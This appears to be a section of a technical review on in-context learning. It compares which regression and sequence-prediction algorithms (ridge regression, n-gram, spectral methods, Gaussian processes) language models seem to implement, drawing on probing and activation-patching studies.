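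Prior knowledge can also make a network look better than any standard solver. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on quadratic functions with 21 coefficients. One network was trained only on functions from a hidden two-dimensional family. Given four examples, it had a mean squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.68 for ridge regression on all 21 coefficients. They conclude that the network uses the prompt mainly to identify the task within the family. But gradient descent could use the same knowledge through a fixed preconditioner that keeps w within the family, and would then typically need only two examples. A fair test of a language model therefore has to give every candidate solver the model's prior knowledge, and nobody can write that knowledge down in full.

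A further problem is that language models read and write numbers as tokens. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) notes that neither these tokens nor the usual training loss directly encodes how far apart two numbers are. If the correct answer is 3.00, the loss does not automatically treat 2.99 as a smaller mistake than 7.00.

Text models can represent simple numerical quantities internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports that linear probes could decode the step between successive numbers in a sequence, while control probes trained on shuffled labels could not. Finding that step requires only a subtraction, so this result isn't evidence that the model runs a regression solver.

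### Hidden Markov sequences

The closest test of specific algorithms inside text-trained models uses a different task, predicting sequences generated by hidden Markov models. In such a process, a hidden state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (July 2026), Yijia Dai, Gao and colleagues tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training. The models saw only the symbols and had to predict the next one. The experiments covered 75 processes and up to 4,096 symbols of context.

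They compared the predictions with these candidates:

- **Linear n-gram** methods fit a linear map from the last n symbols to the next one.
- **Non-linear n-gram** methods do the same, but from features that represent whole combinations of symbols.
- **Spectral** methods estimate how often pairs and triples of symbols occur, then use these frequencies to update an estimate of the hidden state.
- **Baum–Welch** repeatedly re-estimates the parameters of the hidden process itself.

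No candidate matched the language models on every process and context length. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it did well on short contexts, where the language models were still improving gradually. They proved that transformers can express the other three candidates.

They then examined the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. At each layer, they kept only the directions in which activations varied most and trained a linear probe to predict from these a quantity that each candidate computes. To test whether the model uses this quantity as well as encoding it, they copied part of the activations from one sequence's run into another's and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly.

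The two tests, decoding a prediction and replacing it, often gave different results. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a prediction based only on the latest symbol was easy to decode, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the linear n-gram prediction, based on the last four symbols, had a much stronger effect than replacing the spectral one. When the latest symbol almost revealed the hidden state, all of these replacements worked well. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the ideal estimate of the hidden state could be decoded, but even replacing the whole activation vector did not change the output as predicted.

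Yijia Dai and colleagues conclude that n-gram methods fit best, and describe the models as using finite-window approximations that resemble gradient descent. Their evidence is stronger for the finite window than for gradient descent. They treat linear n-gram methods as one candidate, although this class includes two versions fitted by online gradient descent and one fitted by ridge regression. To compare the candidates, they replaced each method's current prediction, which different solvers can share. They also decoded the fitted linear map from late layers, but this does not show how the model fitted it.

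### Regression with numbers in the prompt

Several studies have given text-trained models numerical regression problems. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) compared models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with 70 versions of nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies or averages the labels of the most similar examples. The language models beat all 70 on every dataset except one, so they were probably doing more than looking up similar examples. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B with ridge regression and random forest baselines on problems with one to three features.

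*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on random functions of one to four variables, with up to 49 examples. It compared the models with nearest-neighbour prediction and with Gaussian-process regression, which is close to the best possible predictor when it knows how the functions were drawn. The language models did much better than nearest neighbours, and their errors generally approached those of the Gaussian process with more examples.

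They also tested what kind of function the models are biased toward by calculating how probable the predictions were under different Gaussian processes. The predictions were more probable under processes that assume rough functions than under those that assume smooth ones. But the same test also favored rough functions when applied to a Gaussian process that assumed smooth ones. The apparent bias may therefore come largely from the test, and it reversed in some cases after a correction.

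**None of these studies compares first-order with second-order solvers, and no published test on a text-trained model appears to do so.** The studies compare only final predictions. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, the noise also had the same variance as the functions. With that much noise, a solver that stopped a few steps early would be hard to distinguish from one that had converged.
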